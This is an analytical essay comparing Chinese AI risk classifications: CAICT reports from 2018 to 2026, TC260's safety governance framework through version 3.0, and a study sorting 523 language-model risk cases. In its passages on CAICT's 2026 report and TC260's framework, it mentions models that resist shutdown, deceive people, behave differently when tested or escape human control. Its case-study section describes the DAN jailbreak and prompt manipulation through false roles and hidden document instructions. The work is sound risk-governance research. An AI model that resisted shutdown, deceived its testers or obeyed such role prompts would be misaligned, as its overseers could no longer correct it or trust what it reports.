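In 2018, CAICT divided AI security into three dimensions: risks, applications and management. "Applications" meant using AI for security work, and "management" meant the laws, standards, tests and trained staff needed to control the risks.

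CAICT sorted the risks into six classes. Four (network, data, algorithm and information) concerned cyberspace. CAICT added society and the nation because it expected trouble to spread from cyberspace into the economy and politics as AI became part of ordinary industry. The societal class covered unemployment, damage to ethics and physical injury. The national class covered military uses of AI and its influence on public opinion.

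These classes mostly describe what is at risk, so faults and their consequences often appear together. The data class includes both biased or tampered training data, which is a fault in the system, and private information that AI exposes. The network class includes both flaws in machine-learning frameworks and attackers' use of AI. Sorting the white paper's risks into endogenous and derivative would require splitting both classes.

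CAICT did draw one distinction that resembles the later one between endogenous and derivative security. It separated immature technology, such as algorithms nobody can explain, from malicious use by people. But this leaves out harm from AI that works well and is used without malice, such as unemployment, which CAICT itself lists.

DigiChina's translation contains neither "endogenous" nor "derivative". A translation can obscure the original Chinese terms, so CAICT's own summary of the scheme in the 2019 white paper is better evidence. In that summary, CAICT also uses neither term and attributes the risks to the "limitations" (局限性) of the technology and the "breadth" (广泛性) of its use.

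The 2019 paper comes closer in substance to the division between endogenous and derivative security. CAICT sorts data risks into three groups. The first is risks that AI itself faces (自身面临), such as poisoned training data. The second is risks that the use of AI causes (应用导致), such as excessive collection of personal data, and here CAICT cites a Chinese face-recognition company that leaked information on more than 2.5 million people. The third is existing problems that the use of AI makes worse (应用加剧), such as disputes over who owns data.

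CAICT's second group also includes a 2017 case from Zhejiang province, in which criminals used AI to read the distorted-image CAPTCHAs that websites use to block automated programs. The AI was right more than 95 per cent of the time, and the criminals' service handled 25.9 billion requests in the three months before police shut it down.

Bias fits the division less neatly. CAICT traced it to training data, noting that Chinese web data represents young people in prosperous regions better than children, the old or people in remote areas. It still listed bias as a risk of use, because biased decisions threaten social fairness. Sorting by origin would have put bias in the first group.

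### Half of the pair in 2020

CAICT limited its 2020 framework to AI's 内生安全. This covered security risks in infrastructure, design and development, as well as decisions that go out of control as a direct result of those risks. CAICT left misuse mainly to the law and regulators, but it expected companies to check beforehand that an application had a lawful purpose.

At a security conference in 2018, a team from Baidu stuck a specially made picture on the back of a car, and a self-driving system failed to detect the car. If a driverless vehicle with that weakness hit someone, the crash would fall within CAICT's definition because it followed directly from a fault in the algorithm. A convincing fake video of a politician would fall outside the definition, even if it caused a riot. CAICT's 2020 definition therefore separated faults from misuse, and the endogenous category included some damage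 in the outside world.

CAICT had no matching term for what it left out, and the framework does not use 衍生 ("derivative"). The framework is therefore weak evidence that CAICT had adopted the division between endogenous and derivative security.

CAICT also writes of "ensuring" and "raising" 内生安全, which is closer to Wu Jiangxing's use of the term to mean a strength. One of the framework's measures has several models do the same job, which resembles part of Wu's method of defence, but CAICT does not require Wu's constant replacement of components.

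CAICT said it wrote the framework because companies were spending little on AI security, most of the available techniques were still in research or small trials, and existing network security frameworks did not suit AI. The framework maps risks across the eight stages of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. For example, a company might choose an unlawful purpose at the first stage, or leak personal information at the last by destroying a system carelessly.

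It also adapted a five-level scale of security capabilities from the security analyst Robert M. Lee. A company starts by designing its systems securely, then adds fixed defences around them, then a team of specialists who watch for attacks and respond. The last two levels are intelligence about threats and lawful action against attackers. Each level is harder to build than the one before and gives less protection for the money. CAICT thought existing technology could support only the first two levels.

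The framework went beyond its stated scope. One of its three detailed examples is deepfakes, alongside self-driving cars and credit scoring, and it recommends tools for detecting malicious applications. This is sensible, since a video platform has to find fake videos whether or not their makers are caught. But it shows that even CAICT found it hard to give companies useful advice about faults without also addressing misuse. A 2022 edition of the framework followed, and CAICT names it as one of the foundations of its January 2026 report.

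### Both halves in 2024

CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report clearly uses the division. The heading of one section describes endogenous and derivative security as intertwined, and a diagram in that section shows what each covers.

CAICT's endogenous class contains problems with data, algorithms and models, software and infrastructure. Like Gu and colleagues, but unlike Jia and colleagues, CAICT counts attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses as endogenous. It also includes loss of control, as a problem that can arise while a system is running.

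CAICT sorts derivative problems by whom they affect. Problems for individuals and organisations include leaked secrets, fraud and copyright disputes. Problems for the state and society include false information, political interference and changes in employment. For humanity as a whole, CAICT lists energy use and the danger that AI will help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

CAICT's explanation of how the two classes are related is less convincing than its lists. CAICT describes derivative problems as endogenous risks that extend further when people interact with AI. This fits a biased model that leads an employer to reject good candidates, but not CAICT's example of a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that cost HK$200 million, since the fakes had to be good to deceive anyone. The carbon emissions from training a model fit even less well, because they require neither a fault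 nor interaction with users and occur before the model is released.

"Derivative" here is probably better read as meaning effects outside the system, whatever their cause, which covers everything on the list. On this reading, the 2024 division differs from the one in 2020, when CAICT separated harm caused by faults from harm caused by misuse.

Privacy appears in both classes, with some justification. A developer who trains a model on uncleaned data may build personal information into it, and CAICT calls this endogenous. A worker who types a trade secret into a chatbot creates a derivative problem. The developer can remove or disguise the personal information, but the worker's employer needs rules about what staff may type.

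CAICT then gives companies a process for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. At the identification stage, it changes the names of the classes slightly, to the system's "own technical layer" (自身技术层) and the "derivative application layer" (衍生应用层). It covers the technical layer in detail, advising companies to disguise personal data, look for poisoned examples, simulate attacks on models, scan software for back doors and watch for misuse of computing resources.

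CAICT devotes only one sentence to the derivative layer, advising companies to study the risks at each level, install systems that detect abnormal behaviour, and use review tools to track the technology through development and use. A bank could start work on the technical advice right away, but it would learn much less about how to judge whether its loan software was increasing unemployment or weakening public trust.

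The division matters less once a company has identified its risks. CAICT tells companies to compare the severity of each risk with the level they can accept, and to give priority to risks that greatly exceed it. A company might cancel a dangerous deployment, reduce a risk with cheap measures, buy insurance against a financial loss, or accept a small risk and keep monitoring it. It can make any of these choices without knowing whether the risk is endogenous or derivative.

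CAICT also does not present the division as the Chinese state's way of classifying AI. When it compares China with the European Union, the United States, Britain and Singapore, it says China classifies risks by the setting in which people use AI and grades them by the harm they could do.

### What moved in January 2026

In the AI Safety Governance Research Report, CAICT says that technical progress is creating new endogenous problems and that wider use is creating new derivative ones. It adds two challenges for industry: managing AI inside a company and cooperating between companies.

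Much of the endogenous section is about models becoming more capable. CAICT's tests found that language models invented falsehoods in more than 10 per cent of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 per cent. CAICT warns that skill at creative tasks such as writing code often comes with less factual accuracy. The section also covers models that resist shutdown, deceive people or behave differently when tested. In 2024, CAICT had mentioned loss of control as an endogenous problem but did not describe such behaviour.

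The derivative section covers emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination and false information. CAICT cites a lawsuit against the American software company Workday, whose hiring tool allegedly rejected applicants over 40 within seconds. CAICT says such discrimination can come from historical prejudice in the training data, so a fault inside the system harms a group of job seekers. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT lists bias from combining text, images and sound as endogenous.

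CAICT's classification of software flaws changed more abruptly. In 2024, it cited security holes in several open-source projects, including LocalAI, as an example of an endogenous problem. In January 2026, it classed flaws in the software supply chain as derivative. Its example was Ollama, a tool that many organisations use to run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. By default, Ollama left a network port open without requiring a password, so an outsider could steal information or shut the service down.

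LocalAI and Ollama do the same kind of job, so the nature of the software does not explain the move. CAICT may have classified the problem by where it appears, since an exposed port becomes dangerous when an organisation installs the tool and connects it to a network. But CAICT does not give this reason, and a developer could prevent the problem by requiring a password from the start. Because the two reports count different things as "derivative" problems, their totals are not directly comparable.

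The wording also changes within the 2026 report. When CAICT introduces its recommendations, it pairs endogenous security with application risk (应用风险) instead of derivative security. It then says that decisions during development determine a system's "endogenous security capability" (内生安全能力), which is a strength. Later it describes energy companies that want "endogenous design" for AI security, with checks for abnormal behaviour and a way to return a system to an earlier safe state.

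### Other divisions for the practical work

CAICT organises its 2026 recommendations by a scheme called "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵), not by the division between endogenous and derivative security. The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of AI. A company can identify its own tasks more easily in this scheme than in a list of endogenous and derivative risks.

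A small firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model usually knows little about the model's training data or internal workings. CAICT says that such a firm can add a knowledge base or filters, but cannot effectively prevent endogenous risks. Telling the firm to solve all its endogenous problems would therefore be useless. Instead, it has to choose a model carefully, test it in the intended setting and limit what reaches its customers.

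CAICT's banking example follows this approach. The Postal Savings Bank of China uses a sensitive-word filter and a small, specially trained model to check both customers' questions and the chatbot's answers. These checks can keep some of the large model's mistakes from reaching a customer, but they do not repair the model itself.

The recommendations also cover some derivative problems that received only a sentence in 2024. For emotional dependence, CAICT suggests that companies monitor how long people use a chatbot and how emotionally involved they become, and then adjust its responses. This advice appears under the use of AI, along with access controls, labels for AI-generated content and tools that detect fakes.

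CAICT again divides the subject differently when it evaluates models. The 2025 version of its safety benchmark covers content, protection, applications, settings and frontier risks. The Chinese AI industry alliance it works with has voluntary safety commitments on risk management, models, data, infrastructure, transparency and frontier research. By the January 2026 report, 22 companies had signed them. Neither the benchmark nor the commitments involve separating endogenous from derivative risk.

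Another CAICT report, released in November 2025, supports the same conclusion. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and gave loss of control medium-low priority. CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

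The distinction between malfunction and misuse is close to the one CAICT drew in 2018 between immature technology and malicious use. It suits this kind of test well because a better programmer makes fewer mistakes but may produce more dangerous malware, so a developer needs separate scores for faulty code and malware.

### From the state's problems to the company's

The changes in CAICT's schemes partly reflect a change in its intended readers. In 2018, much of its advice was for the state. CAICT wanted China to treat AI security as a matter of national strategy, reduce its dependence on foreign technology and develop its own sensors, chips and basic algorithms. It also suggested that universities cut enrolment in subjects that prepared students for jobs AI could take. A list that ended with society and the nation suited this advice.

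By 2020, CAICT was telling companies how to build up their defences. In 2024, it put "industry-oriented" (面向产业) in the subtitle of its report and explained why companies had to do more. AI changes faster than laws can be written, and national regulators have trouble enforcing rules on open models that circulate worldwide. Responsibility is also spread along a chain of suppliers. A developer may adapt someone else's model and build it into a larger product that neither of them fully understands.

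The January 2026 report has separate sections on finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. For hospitals, CAICT discusses better medical data and systems that look up reliable sources before answering. For mines, it describes checking an AI's instructions against fixed safety rules before anyone acts on them. These are problems that individual managers face with their own machines and budgets.

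Different authorship may explain part of the change. CAICT's Security Research Institute produced the 2019 and 2020 papers, and its authors describe the 2018 white paper as their own team's work. CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute produced the 2024 report. The new authors could have introduced the pair without CAICT as a whole having decided that the old classes were wrong.

The shift towards companies was never complete. CAICT was already asking for more corporate self-discipline in 2018, and in 2024 it still warned about threats to political security. In January 2026 it recognised that companies cannot deal with job losses or emotional dependence through their own management alone. For example, a chatbot company can limit a lonely teenager's late-night conversations, but it cannot provide friends, a school counsellor or a parent at home.

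## How did the official frameworks go from two classes of risk to three?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three classes of risk: endogenous (内生), application (应用) and derivative (衍生). Version 1.0, from 2024, had only the first two. Version 2.0 added the derivative class in 2025 by moving ethical risks out of the application class and adding new entries. The Framework now has both of the classes that Fang and CAICT use, but its separate application class makes its derivative class narrower than CAICT's.

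| Class and official English | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 内生, "inherent" | Models and algorithms; data; AI systems | Kept | Models; algorithms; data; computing facilities and operating environment |
| 应用, "application" | Cyberspace; real world; cognition; ethics | Kept, but ethics moved out | Agents, embodied AI and cybersecurity, among others |
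| 衍生, "derivative" or "secondary" | No such class | Employment; natural resources; emotional dependence; ethics | Social structure; environment; culture; ethics; AI escaping human control |

### Who writes the Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* came out on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during China's annual cybersecurity week.

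TC260 publishes the Framework and drafts it with other organisations. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the committee organised the drafting of version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the Cyberspace Administration's centre for data and technical support, and other research institutes and companies. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for version 2.0, in which the government worked with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies.

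Both bodies that Xinhua names belong to the internet regulator, while CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. We therefore can't assume that the Framework took its division of risks directly from CAICT, although CAICT staff may have been among the other contributors. The dates would allow for such borrowing, since CAICT used "endogenous" and "derivative" together in December 2024, nine months before TC260 did.

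Yearly revision is fast for an official document. In an interview with CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the pace as 小步快跑 (running in small, quick steps). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the pace politically, arguing that the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI and that the annual updates let it keep its influence. Wen thinks regulators can measure companies against the Framework even though no company is obliged to follow it.

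### Two classes in 2024

Version 1.0 has 26 risk entries, 13 in each of two classes. TC260 wrote that it identified risks from "two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". The inherent class is divided into three groups (models and algorithms, data, and AI systems), but these are not separate classes. Nothing in the document is titled "derivative" or "secondary".

The application class has four groups. The cyberspace group includes office workers typing business secrets into a chatbot and fakes that can get past face recognition. The real-world group covers ordinary crime, help with making weapons, and dangerous mistakes in fields such as transport and medicine. The cognitive group has entries on propaganda campaigns and "information cocoons", in which a recommendation system keeps showing people what they already like.

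TC260 had explained that AI risks stem from technical flaws and from "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". The ethical group differs from the others because much of it comes from neither source. Its three entries cover discrimination and the gap between regions that have AI and regions that don't, changes to the traditional social order, and AI becoming uncontrollable.

Suppose a clothing factory buys software to plan how workers cut its cloth. The software works as promised, and the factory dismisses half of its pattern cutters. Some of their children decide that a trade is no longer worth learning. TC260's entry on the social order covers such effects, including changed attitudes to work, education and having children. Because the software has no relevant flaw and the factory hasn't misused it, such cases fit more naturally in the derivative class, whether or not that was why TC260 created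 it.

AI Safety in China credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most advanced models. But TC260 put two of the gravest dangers in separate groups. It placed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the real-world group and uncontrollable AI in the ethical group, which also covered changing views on family life.

### What moved in 2025 and what was new

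According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, version 2.0 kept the overall structure of version 1.0 but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them.

Among the new entries, Sheehan and Singer point to one on falling demand for labour. On this subject, Version 1.0 had mentioned only changes in people's views of employment. The prediction that employers will need fewer people is more worrying, and a government can check it against employment figures.

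AI's strain on supplies of electricity, land and water was also new. None of the 26 entries in version 1.0 covers it, and energy appears there only as an industry that uses AI. A data centre in a dry county may draw on the same river as the surrounding farms, leaving them with less water even if its models are excellent and its customers obey the law.

Emotional dependence was also new. It is harder to separate from the way people use a product, because a companion chatbot may be working as designed when a user can't stop talking to it. If the company deliberately encouraged the attachment, calling it a side effect would understate the company's responsibility.

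Most of the ethical risks, by contrast, were already in version 1.0, and version 2.0 moved them. TC260 had given ethics a group of its own in 2024. Wen's account to CCTV News could suggest that TC260 had ignored ethics in version 1.0, because Wen said that version concentrated on endogenous and application risks, and that version 2.0 went further by considering derivative risks to employment and ethics.

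The English version of the interview is confusing too, because it makes application risk sound like a kind of inherent risk. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes version 1.0 as being about "the inherent risks of both AI and the application of the technology". In the Chinese interview, Wen names inherent risk (内生安全风险) and application risk (应用安全风险) as two separate kinds.

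TC260's derivative class is narrower than CAICT's because TC260 still counts fraud, crime and other abuse as application risks. CAICT called the Hong Kong deepfake fraud a derivative problem, but under TC260's scheme it is an application risk.

In 2024, TC260 used much the same two classes as Jia and colleagues. Its later scheme keeps "application risk" for what people do with AI and uses "derivative" for wider effects that may occur without anyone doing wrong.

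### The three classes in version 3.0

TC260 now bases each class of risk on a different view of AI. Endogenous risks arise because AI, as a product of information technology, unavoidably has flaws in its models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and operating environment. Application risks arise because AI, as a tool that raises productivity, can be misused, abused or used maliciously. Derivative risks arise because AI, as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, affects social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control.

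The reasoning about endogenous and application risks is as general as Fang's argument and would also apply to a lorry. The reasoning about derivative risks is more specific to AI, because it depends on AI imitating human intelligence, which a lorry doesn't do. It fits some derivative risks less well than others, though. For example, a data centre's water use doesn't depend on whether its computers are imitating human intelligence.

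#### Seventeen endogenous entries

The endogenous class has grown from 13 entries in version 1.0 to 17, and models and algorithms now have separate groups. The model group covers hallucination, unexpected behaviour, unreliable safety mechanisms, and attacks that insert hidden instructions or tamper with the model.

In the entry on safety mechanisms, TC260 treats closed and open models differently. The maker of a closed model designs its safety rules alone, so outsiders have trouble auditing them and users can't adjust them. With an open model, anybody who downloads it may be able to weaken or remove the safety rules. If the developer discovers that its open model gives instructions for making a poison, it can publish a better version, but it can't repair the copies already on other people's computers.

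The algorithm group keeps three subjects from version 1.0: systems that nobody can explain, bias, and poor performance in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

The list of data risks is the longest, with seven entries. One entry, which does not appear in version 1.0, covers synthetic data, meaning computer-generated text, images or other material used for training. If developers repeatedly add synthetic data to training sets without checking it, a model's output can become less realistic, omit rare cases and amplify existing errors. For example, the generated case notes used to train a medical model might describe thousands of typical heart attacks but hardly any unusual ones. TC260 also warns that someone could use synthetic data to infer the sensitive data from which it was generated.

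TC260 also added the risk that a model gives out false or incomplete information about a person, and it extended the entry on poisoning beyond training. The entry now covers an attacker who poisons a properly trained system by altering a document it consults or something an agent has stored in its memory.

The last group covers chips and computing networks, software components (including the skills and plugins that agents call on), and the supply chain. TC260's main supply-chain concern, as in 2024, is that foreign export controls could cut off chips, software and services.

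#### Agents at the head of the application class

TC260 has reorganised the application class more thoroughly. In 2024 the class began with cyberspace risks such as false information, but it now begins with *agents* (AI systems that can plan a task and carry it out using other software), followed by robots and other embodied AI.

The agent group has four entries, and a single errand could involve all of them. Suppose a traveller asks a phone assistant to book the cheapest train to Chengdu for Friday and gives it access to a bank account.

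- **Identity and permissions:** the assistant needs to pay for one ticket, but its access would let it empty the account. A thief who steals its login details gets the same power.
- **Reasoning and planning:** it gives "cheapest" more weight than "Friday" and books a train for Sunday.
- **Calling tools:** an attacker has tampered with the ticketing plugin, which returns a false price.
- **Memory:** it has stored the number of an expired passport and enters it on the booking.

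A chatbot that only answered questions could have made some of these mistakes too, but the traveller would probably have noticed the wrong day before paying. An agent can make the payment itself, so the traveller may not notice a mistake until they see the receipt.

For embodied AI, TC260 lists perception errors, physical damage, harm from close contact with people, and coordination failures. The entry on coordination covers fleets of warehouse robots and groups of connected vehicles, where one machine's fault can spread to the others. The entry on human contact includes emotional dependence and manipulation. A patient's emotional dependence on a care robot is therefore an application risk in version 3.0, though emotional dependence entered the Framework as a derivative risk in version 2.0.

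Version 1.0 had one main entry on cyberattacks, covering criminals and others who use AI to attack faster or more cheaply. Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own group. TC260 says that an attacker can now give orders in everyday language and have AI carry out a complicated attack. A new entry covers defenders, whose systems may fail because they depend on fixed rules and samples of known attacks. The group also includes attacks that an agent starts by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

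The entry on defenders is unusual because the weakness need not be in an AI system. A hospital that uses no AI could still be in danger because its old firewall was built for slower attackers. The risk belongs in this class only because the attackers' use of AI makes the firewall inadequate.

#### A short derivative class with two English names

The derivative class is the shortest, at about two pages according to the Chinese contents list, compared with about three for endogenous risks and six for application risks. Length is a crude measure of importance, but it suggests where the drafters had most to add.

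Its title has also broadened slightly in meaning. Wen describes the 2025 additions as risks derived from the *application* of AI. The heading in version 3.0 is 人工智能衍生安全风险, "derivative security risks of AI", without the word "application". This wording better fits harms that begin before anyone applies a model, such as those from the electricity used to train it.

In English, TC260 calls this class "secondary safety risks" in the chapter that classifies risks and "derivative safety risks" in the chapter on how to address them. The Chinese word is 衍生 in both chapters. "Secondary" is more likely to mislead, because it can also mean "less important". 衍生 doesn't imply that, and the class includes risks as serious as AI escaping human control.

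### Why TC260 revised it again

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Models have become better at planning long jobs and remembering what they have done, and products such as personal assistants and agent phones have brought these abilities to ordinary users. TC260 is also concerned that AI is changing the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, that online dangers are spreading into the physical world, and that AI may be starting to accelerate its own improvement.

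Wen says the shift to agents came at the end of 2025, after version 2.0 was released. Wen also told CCTV News that people used to carry their behaviour from the physical world into the virtual one, but an agent's actions in the virtual world can now affect the physical one.

This is partly right, but version 1.0 already had a group called "real-world risks" in 2024, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis among its examples. The newer problem is that one general-purpose system can choose its own steps, call on other programs and affect many things its designer never considered, whereas a driving system is unlikely to do anything unrelated to driving.

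CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes another change, from a focus on single technical steps to the whole process, including data, models, applications and supply chains, but it overstates how new this is. In 2024, TC260 had already written that risks exist "at every stage throughout the AI chain" and included entries on data and supply chains. The changes are clearer in the detail, especially in the space given to agents. Version 3.0 also has an appendix of about nine pages in Chinese on managing agents' risks.

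TC260 placed agents in the application class rather than creating a fourth class, presumably because a model becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and gives it permission to act. The three classes of 2025 therefore remained in place a year later, although their contents had changed a great deal.

### Xi Jinping's two words

On 17 July 2026, two months before version 3.0 came out, China's president used both of the scholars' words when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, Xi (2026) called for close attention to 各类内生和衍生风险, "all kinds of endogenous and derivative risks" that AI brings about.

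The English translation of the speech quoted in Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* has "inherent and secondary risks", which could stand for several Chinese phrases, so the original wording can't be determined from it. Two months later, TC260 also used "secondary" in the English heading of its derivative class. TC260's translators may have been following the speech, or they may have chosen the word independently.

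Because 风险 ("risks") directly follows the two terms, Xi clearly meant 内生 in Fang's sense and not as Wu Jiangxing's method of defence.

He did not mention application risk by name, but later in the same sentence he called for preventing 滥用恶用 (abuse and malicious use). TC260 uses both words, along with "misuse", to define the application class. He thus touched on the subjects of all three classes in version 3.0 in one sentence, without presenting them as a classification.

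The speech clearly influenced the wording of version 3.0. TC260 opens its preface with a sentence taken almost whole from Xi, about technologies that release enormous energy and bring both opportunities and challenges. It says the Framework seeks the right answers to four "questions of the age" from the same speech, including how people should get along with machines that begin to think. TC260 also repeats Xi's call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

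The classes can't have come from the speech, because TC260 already had all three in September 2025. If there was any borrowing, Xi's speechwriters more likely took the pair from the Framework or another official document. By then the pair had circulated among state bodies for at least a year and a half.

This shows that the scholars' vocabulary had reached the highest level of Chinese politics, but not how it got there or whether the scholars influenced Xi. Xi mentioned no scholar, and a speechwriter in 2026 had many more recent sources than Fang's 2020 book. The words are also less distinctive than their English translations suggest. Chinese officials regularly talk about 内生动力, the "endogenous impetus" of an economy, and 衍生 is an ordinary word for anything that develops out of something else.

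Still, the two words together are stronger evidence than either word alone. Someone who didn't know the debate could easily have written "technical and social risks", and Xi's audience would have understood it just as well. Whoever drafted the sentence probably knew the scholars' terms, even if that person had never heard of Fang.

One of the principles in version 3.0 is also tempting to read as a short form of Fang's scheme, because it puts 内生, 赋能 and 衍生 side by side. In it, TC260 promises to analyse risks that are 技术内生、应用赋能、衍生扩散, roughly those that grow within the technology, come from applying it to empower other activities, or spread as its effects.

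But the middle term means different things in the two schemes. In Fang's, it refers to the benefit of using AI to improve security, while in TC260's it refers to a source of risk. 赋能 is also common in Chinese policy. In July, Xi used it to express the hope that AI would "empower" every industry, without mentioning security. A drafter's account of where the three classes came from would be much better evidence than these resemblances.

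Xi's speech also gives no examples of endogenous or derivative risks, so it leaves unclear how to classify deepfake fraud. CAICT's 2024 report and the Framework put it in different classes.

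## Does the division sort risks cleanly?

The division sorts some risks cleanly, but not attacks, which need both an attacker outside the system and a weakness inside it. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried to separate the two categories clearly in their 2026 study of large language models in *Strategic Study of CAE*.

Fang's earlier scheme paired endogenous risk with derivative risk, but Jia and colleagues pair it with application risk because they find existing research divided. Some researchers look for technical causes in data, algorithms and models, while others study harm to fairness, people's rights and culture. According to the study, each group has its own vocabulary, one for engineering repairs and the other for ethics and policy, and neither sees the whole risk. The same criticism applies to any scheme that lists faults and harm under separate headings without connecting them.

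### What sets a risk off

Jia and colleagues use a *trigger test*, classifying a risk by whether an outside party set it off. A chatbot that invents a court case has an endogenous problem, but if a user tricks the same chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock, that is an application risk.

The test is based on social systems theory, in which a system maintains itself through its own operations and stays distinct from its environment. On this view, a language model builds and rebuilds its knowledge during training, and this process unavoidably produces hallucination and bias. Risk also comes from the model's exchanges with users and other software, through which outsiders can exploit its weaknesses.

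The theory fits language models only loosely. People at a company choose a model's training data and decide when to stop training, so "inside the system" has to include many human decisions.

Jia and colleagues also match each class with a school of thought in safety science. *Safety-I* aims to stop known problems from happening again, by analysing failures and removing defects. They apply it to application risks, where the task is to keep attackers out. *Safety-II* aims to keep a system working under changing conditions, and they apply it to endogenous risks, because nobody can remove all of a model's uncertainty.

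This match is also loose. Analysing failures and removing defects helps with a biased model at least as much as with one under attack. Defenders also need Safety-II because attackers keep inventing new methods. For hallucination in medicine and law, Jia and colleagues themselves recommend a mandatory check against authoritative sources, which is a Safety-I barrier.

A more serious problem is that the article defines the test in two ways. In the theoretical part, application risks include mistaken use and changes in the environment, and the outside party may be a well-meaning user. The part that defines the classes, however, requires a clear intention to attack for something to count as an application risk.

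The hospital in the invented example used a model on scans from a different make of scanner than the one it was trained on. Under the broad version of the test, this is an application risk because the environment changed, but under the narrow version it is endogenous because nobody attacked anything. Jia and colleagues used the narrow version to sort their cases, so that is the version to judge.

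### How they classified 523 cases

The researchers used 219 publications, mostly conference papers, to identify ten aspects of a language model and its surroundings that can contribute to risk. They then collected cases from research papers, technical reports and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and filled in a standard form called a "risk label card" for each case.

Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, made the first assessment. Software converted their answers into lists of numbers to measure how similar the answers were. If they were similar enough, the one closest to the consensus went on the card. Otherwise, three human experts reviewed the card, and two more settled the few remaining disputes.

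In a trial on 100 cases, this procedure raised agreement from 0.74, for human labelling alone, to 0.89. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 0.89 shows high consistency, but consistent labels can still be wrong. The human experts saw only the cards on which the models disagreed, so they would not have seen a mistake that all six models made. Wu Jiangxing's method of defence has the same weakness when the models that vote are similar.

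After quality checks, 523 cards remained, covering January 2021 to December 2024. Of these, 210 were from the United States, 143 from China, 93 from the European Union and 77 from other places. About 41 per cent came from internet technology and 19 per cent from finance.

The researchers grouped similar cards into 28 types of risk and then into nine categories. They counted 255 cases as endogenous and 268 as application risks.

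| Class | Category | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Hallucination | Factual errors; self-contradiction |
| Endogenous | Bias and discrimination | Systematic bias; stereotypes; loaded wording |
| Endogenous | Limits and transparency | Advice beyond the model's ability; claims without a traceable source |
| Endogenous | Privacy and sensitive information | Accidental leaks of personal, commercial or restricted information |
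| Application | Training contamination | Poisoned data; back doors; altered weights; malicious fine-tuning |
| Application | Adversarial examples | Attacks with knowledge of the model, without it, or on many models at once |
| Application | Prompt manipulation | Forbidden requests; false roles; gradual persuasion; instructions hidden in documents |
| Application | Service abuse | Overloading; forbidden deployment; infringement of intellectual property |
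| Application | Information theft | Probing safeguards; copying a model; detecting or reconstructing training data |

Researchers are more likely to write a conference paper about a clever attack than about a chatbot giving the wrong date for a battle, so the nearly even split doesn't measure how often each kind of risk occurs. Jia and colleagues themselves describe endogenous risks as frequent but usually low or moderate in harm, and application risks as rarer and more harmful.

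Jia and colleagues also report that all 28 groups fell on one side of the division or the other. This result is partly due to the design of their card, which had a field for "endogenous security / application security" and required the models and experts to choose one. It is therefore weaker evidence that the risks really come in two kinds.

Jia and colleagues' own sample card shows how much that choice can hide. It describes the "DAN" ("do anything now") jailbreak, in which a user tells ChatGPT to play a character who ignores the rules, and classes it as an application risk. The card also lists weaknesses inside the system that made the jailbreak possible, including too few examples of such attacks in training and a design that let a user's instructions override safety instructions. A developer who read only the class might miss these weaknesses, which the company could repair.

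Privacy risks also fall into both categories. Suppose a model has memorised a patient's medical record. If the model repeats the record in answer to an innocent question, the leak is endogenous, but if an attacker extracts it with carefully chosen questions, the leak is information theft and so an application risk. Removing the record from the model would prevent both leaks.

Jia and colleagues count training a model on copyrighted works without permission among the application risks. This is a stranger case, because the developer normally does the training and is neither an outsider nor an attacker in any ordinary sense.

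### From wrong drug advice to "high risk"

The class alone doesn't give a risk its grade. Jia and colleagues score each risk from 1 to 9 on five factors taken from DREAD, an existing method of risk assessment. The factors are damage, reproducibility (how reliably the problem recurs), exploitability (how little skill it takes to set off), affected users and discoverability (how easily it comes to light). They combine the scores into two numbers:

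impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The weights come from experts who compared the factors in pairs. They judged damage to be 1.5 times as important as the number of users affected, and judged reproducibility and exploitability to be each twice as important as discoverability.

The worked example is the search engine's chatbot that gave wrong advice about prescription drugs. It scores 9 for damage, because the advice could kill, and 9 for affected users, because anyone searching for health information could see it. Reproducibility is 7, exploitability 8 and discoverability 6. This gives

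impact = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

likelihood = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

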